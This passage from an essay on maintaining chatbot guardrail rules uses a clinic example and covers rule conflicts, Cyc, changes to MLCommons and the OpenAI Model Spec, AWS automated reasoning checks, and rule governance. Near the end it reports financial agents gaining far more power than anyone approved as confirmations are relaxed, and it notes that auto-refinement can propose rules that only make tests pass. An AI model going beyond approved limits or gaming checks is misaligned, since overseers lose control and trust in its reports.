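OpenAI describes curating thousands of examples by hand to train a traditional classifier, but the clinic has only one example. A language model could generate the rest, as with constitutional classifiers. But retraining adjusts the whole classifier, so the new version might let through something the old one blocked.

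Editing a written policy is by far the fastest way to update the rules. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use. Safety Reasoner uses a lot of compute to apply these policies. Edits don't always work, though. SingGuard often failed to enforce new bans, so the clinic should test the new clause before relying on it.

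### Fifty rules, 1,225 pairs

Whoever adds a rule also has to check it against the others. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 rules make 1,225 pairs and 100 rules make 4,950. Most pairs are harmless, because two rules conflict only if some situation triggers both and they require incompatible things. But if 1% of pairs conflict, someone has to settle about 12 conflicts among 50 rules and about 50 among 100.

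Checking every pair still isn't enough. Suppose the clinic has these rules:

- The chatbot must answer every patient within an hour.
- A clinician must approve any answer about test results.
- Clinicians must not work on chatbot messages at night.

The clinic can obey any two of the three rules together, but not all three when a patient asks about a blood test at midnight. With fifty rules, there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

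If the rules are formal, a solver can search for conflicts between them before they go live. With a written policy, people have to find the conflicts by reading or wait for complaints. Cedar and the ethical governor avoid ranking rules by always letting bans override permissions, but a new ban can then cancel a permission someone relied on without warning.

OpenAI tries to settle some conflicts between rules within the text of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of the rule against lying, which mentions a possible conflict with the rule about being warm. The model should be polite, but it shouldn't tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

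### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

The best-known attempt to write down knowledge on a large scale is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries but stalled once they had used up their initial rules, according to a retrospective essay on neonvagabond.xyz. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it had enough hand-written knowledge.

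Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken a person-century of work to reach roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, which is about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or 45 per working day. The retrospective essay puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or a little under $7 per assertion. The twentyfold rise in labour suggests that Cyc became able to teach itself much later than Lenat hoped, if it ever did.

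A guardrail's ontology is tiny compared with Cyc's. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' value ontology has 1,575 axioms, which one person could write in about seven weeks at Cyc's 1995 rate, though a disputed ethical rule surely takes longer to write than a fact about everyday life.

Upkeep also grows with the size of the ontology. If 5% of Cyc's million axioms had needed revision each year, and revising an axiom took as long as writing one, the work would have required five people full-time. With 30 million assertions, at the later average of 15,000 per person-year, it would have required 100 people.

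The clinic's check needs common sense, for example to recognise that "my Tuesday drip" may mean chemotherapy. Cyc's staff had to enter such knowledge by hand, but a language model has already learned much of it in training, so there is little reason for a project of Cyc's size. The clinic still has to write down its own values, which are a much shorter list, but people disagree about them more.

### How two published policies changed

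The MLCommons hazard list has changed very little. Version 0.5 had 13 categories, with tests for seven (Mattson, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). Version 1.0 has 12 categories, all with tests (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Version 1.1 added French on 11 February 2025 (insideHPC, 2025, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*). It kept the 12 categories and left out bias, because the benchmark tests single exchanges and bias needs a longer context or repeated interactions to detect (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*).

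This stability is probably due in part to the difficulty of adding a category. Each category has 1,000 prompts in the practice test and 1,000 in the official test, so adding one means writing 2,000 prompts in every language. MLCommons would also have to adapt the models that judge the answers, and new overall grades would no longer be comparable with old ones.

Some of the upkeep concerns how people apply the categories. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which a team with expertise in clinical psychiatry worked out how to judge answers about self-harm according to how suicidal the user seems. MLCommons planned to include this guidance in a later version. Tattle, an Indian organisation, wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

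The definition of defamation in version 1.0 doesn't cover people who died less than 25 years ago. A false and damaging statement is unacceptable if the person is alive and acceptable if they died at least 25 years ago, so a statement about a patient who died last year is unclassified. Under the guidance, annotators should treat truly ambiguous content as benign and flag it for review if they can't decide.

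OpenAI has revised its Model Spec much more often. The table lists five revisions, the first four from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the last from *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

| Date | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Ranked OpenAI's fixed rules above all other instructions; added principles for agents, such as limiting side effects | Models were moving beyond chat, and the public had commented |
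| 27 October 2025 | Extended the self-harm guidance to delusions and mania; discouraged emotional reliance on the model | Users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' need for clearer limits and support |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises; removed advice meant for older models | Clarity, and some guidance was out of date |
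| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values; retired most style rules | Models were taking more consequential actions |

Upkeep includes deleting rules. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations before giving an answer. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so the advice is no longer needed.

An update can also lower a rule's priority. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found that the principle on side effects had moved from the top level, which no one can override, to a level that users can override. He regrets the change, although when he consulted a Claude model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

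His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. OpenAI itself advises choosing examples near a decision boundary. GenEth's first driving case had a similar fault, because the program learned nothing from it about weighing lane-keeping against collisions.

OpenAI uses the Model Spec mainly as a target for training and evaluation, so publishing a new version doesn't change how existing models behave. The company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI conceded that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test suite OpenAI uses to measure the gap, a small set of scenarios that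 together cover as many of the document's statements as possible. A runtime check could enforce an urgent rule while the company trains the next model to follow it.

### Machine-written rules

Few companies employ people who can write formal logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that drafts the logic from an ordinary document. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) sets out the main steps:

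1. The customer uploads a document, such as a personnel policy, with instructions about its purpose.
2. The service turns the document into variables and logical rules, and saves them as a numbered version.
3. The customer attaches that version to a guardrail.
4. In use, the guardrail receives a question and a model's answer, and checks the answer against the rules.

Between the second and third steps, someone has to check that the rules mean what the document means. Suppose the clinic's document reads "Staff may tell next of kin about an appointment if the patient has agreed." A literal translation would be:

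(next of kin AND patient agreed) → may tell

This rule permits telling next of kin but doesn't forbid telling anyone else. The clinic meant the reverse:

may tell → (next of kin AND patient agreed)

A reviewer could easily miss the difference, because both versions resemble the sentence. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from each rule to the original text, which help a reviewer find the sentence but wouldn't reveal this mistake. A test case that asks whether the chatbot may tell a neighbour would reveal it, because the right answer is no, but the first rule implies neither yes nor no.

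AWS's service can also generate test questions from the document. These save work, but if the software misread a sentence when it wrote the rule, it may misread it the same way when it writes the test, so a person should decide the right answers independently.

Since June 2026, the service has also been able to diagnose failed tests and propose changes to the rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, customers had found the manual cycle of fixing and retesting the most frustrating part, and a person must approve every change. In the clinic's case, the service might propose the rule "never tell a neighbour", which would make the test pass but wouldn't stop the chatbot from telling the patient's employer.

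AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the tool's accuracy in its title, but according to the post on policy refinement, the figure applies to "unambiguous translations" from natural language to logic. If a fifth of a chatbot's answers were ambiguous, the figure would apply only to the rest.

In *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), which announced the test generator, AWS words the claim differently, as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". If this means that 99% of correct answers pass, it doesn't show how many wrong answers pass, which is what the clinic most needs to know.

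When Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a different tool for machine-written rules, it blocked most of the changes that airline agents tried to make. That result doesn't apply to Amazon's tool, which checks answers rather than tool calls. But it is a good reason for a company to measure how often such a tool wrongly blocks answers on the company's own data before turning it on.

### Who decides what the rules contain

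Anderson and Anderson relied on ethicists, who can give reasons for a verdict and notice when two verdicts conflict. This works best in fields with an established professional ethics, such as medicine. But the project chose only a few ethicists, and patients who disagree with them about refusing treatment have no say in the resulting principle.

Crowd annotation includes many more people and makes their disagreements measurable. The crowd may still be unrepresentative, as Delphi's was, and a majority can share a prejudice. Annotators also judge one example at a time and cannot object to the general rule a model learns from their answers.

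Companies can change a rule quickly, and they see how their own products fail. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model would need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle trade-offs between values and because people need a public text to debate. This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should write them. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Model Spec began with three goals, one of which was to maintain the company's own "license to operate".

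In OpenAI's pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their comments led to some changes, though OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. With the October 2026 version of its rulebook, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

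At MLCommons, a working group open to anyone chose the benchmark's hazards by consensus, so no single company could dictate the list. Most of the group's members were researchers and engineers, though, and some worked for companies such as Google and Meta, whose models the benchmark can grade.

Public bodies have the best claim to decide for people who never chose to deal with a chatbot, such as the mother whose appointment is at stake, and they can enforce their decisions. But they often leave the details to others. Joshi and colleagues point to guidance on financial models that three US banking regulators issued in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but leaves each bank responsible for governing those systems. Standards for AI agents also set goals, such as preventing unauthorised actions, without specifying how a program should meet them.

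Sometimes rules loosen without anyone deciding that they should. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious pilot and then relax its confirmation requirements step by step, until it has far more power than anyone approved. As a source they quote puts it, "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The ethical governor guards against this by requiring two people to approve any change to its permanent constraints. A clinic could adopt this simple safeguard for its consent policy with little effort.
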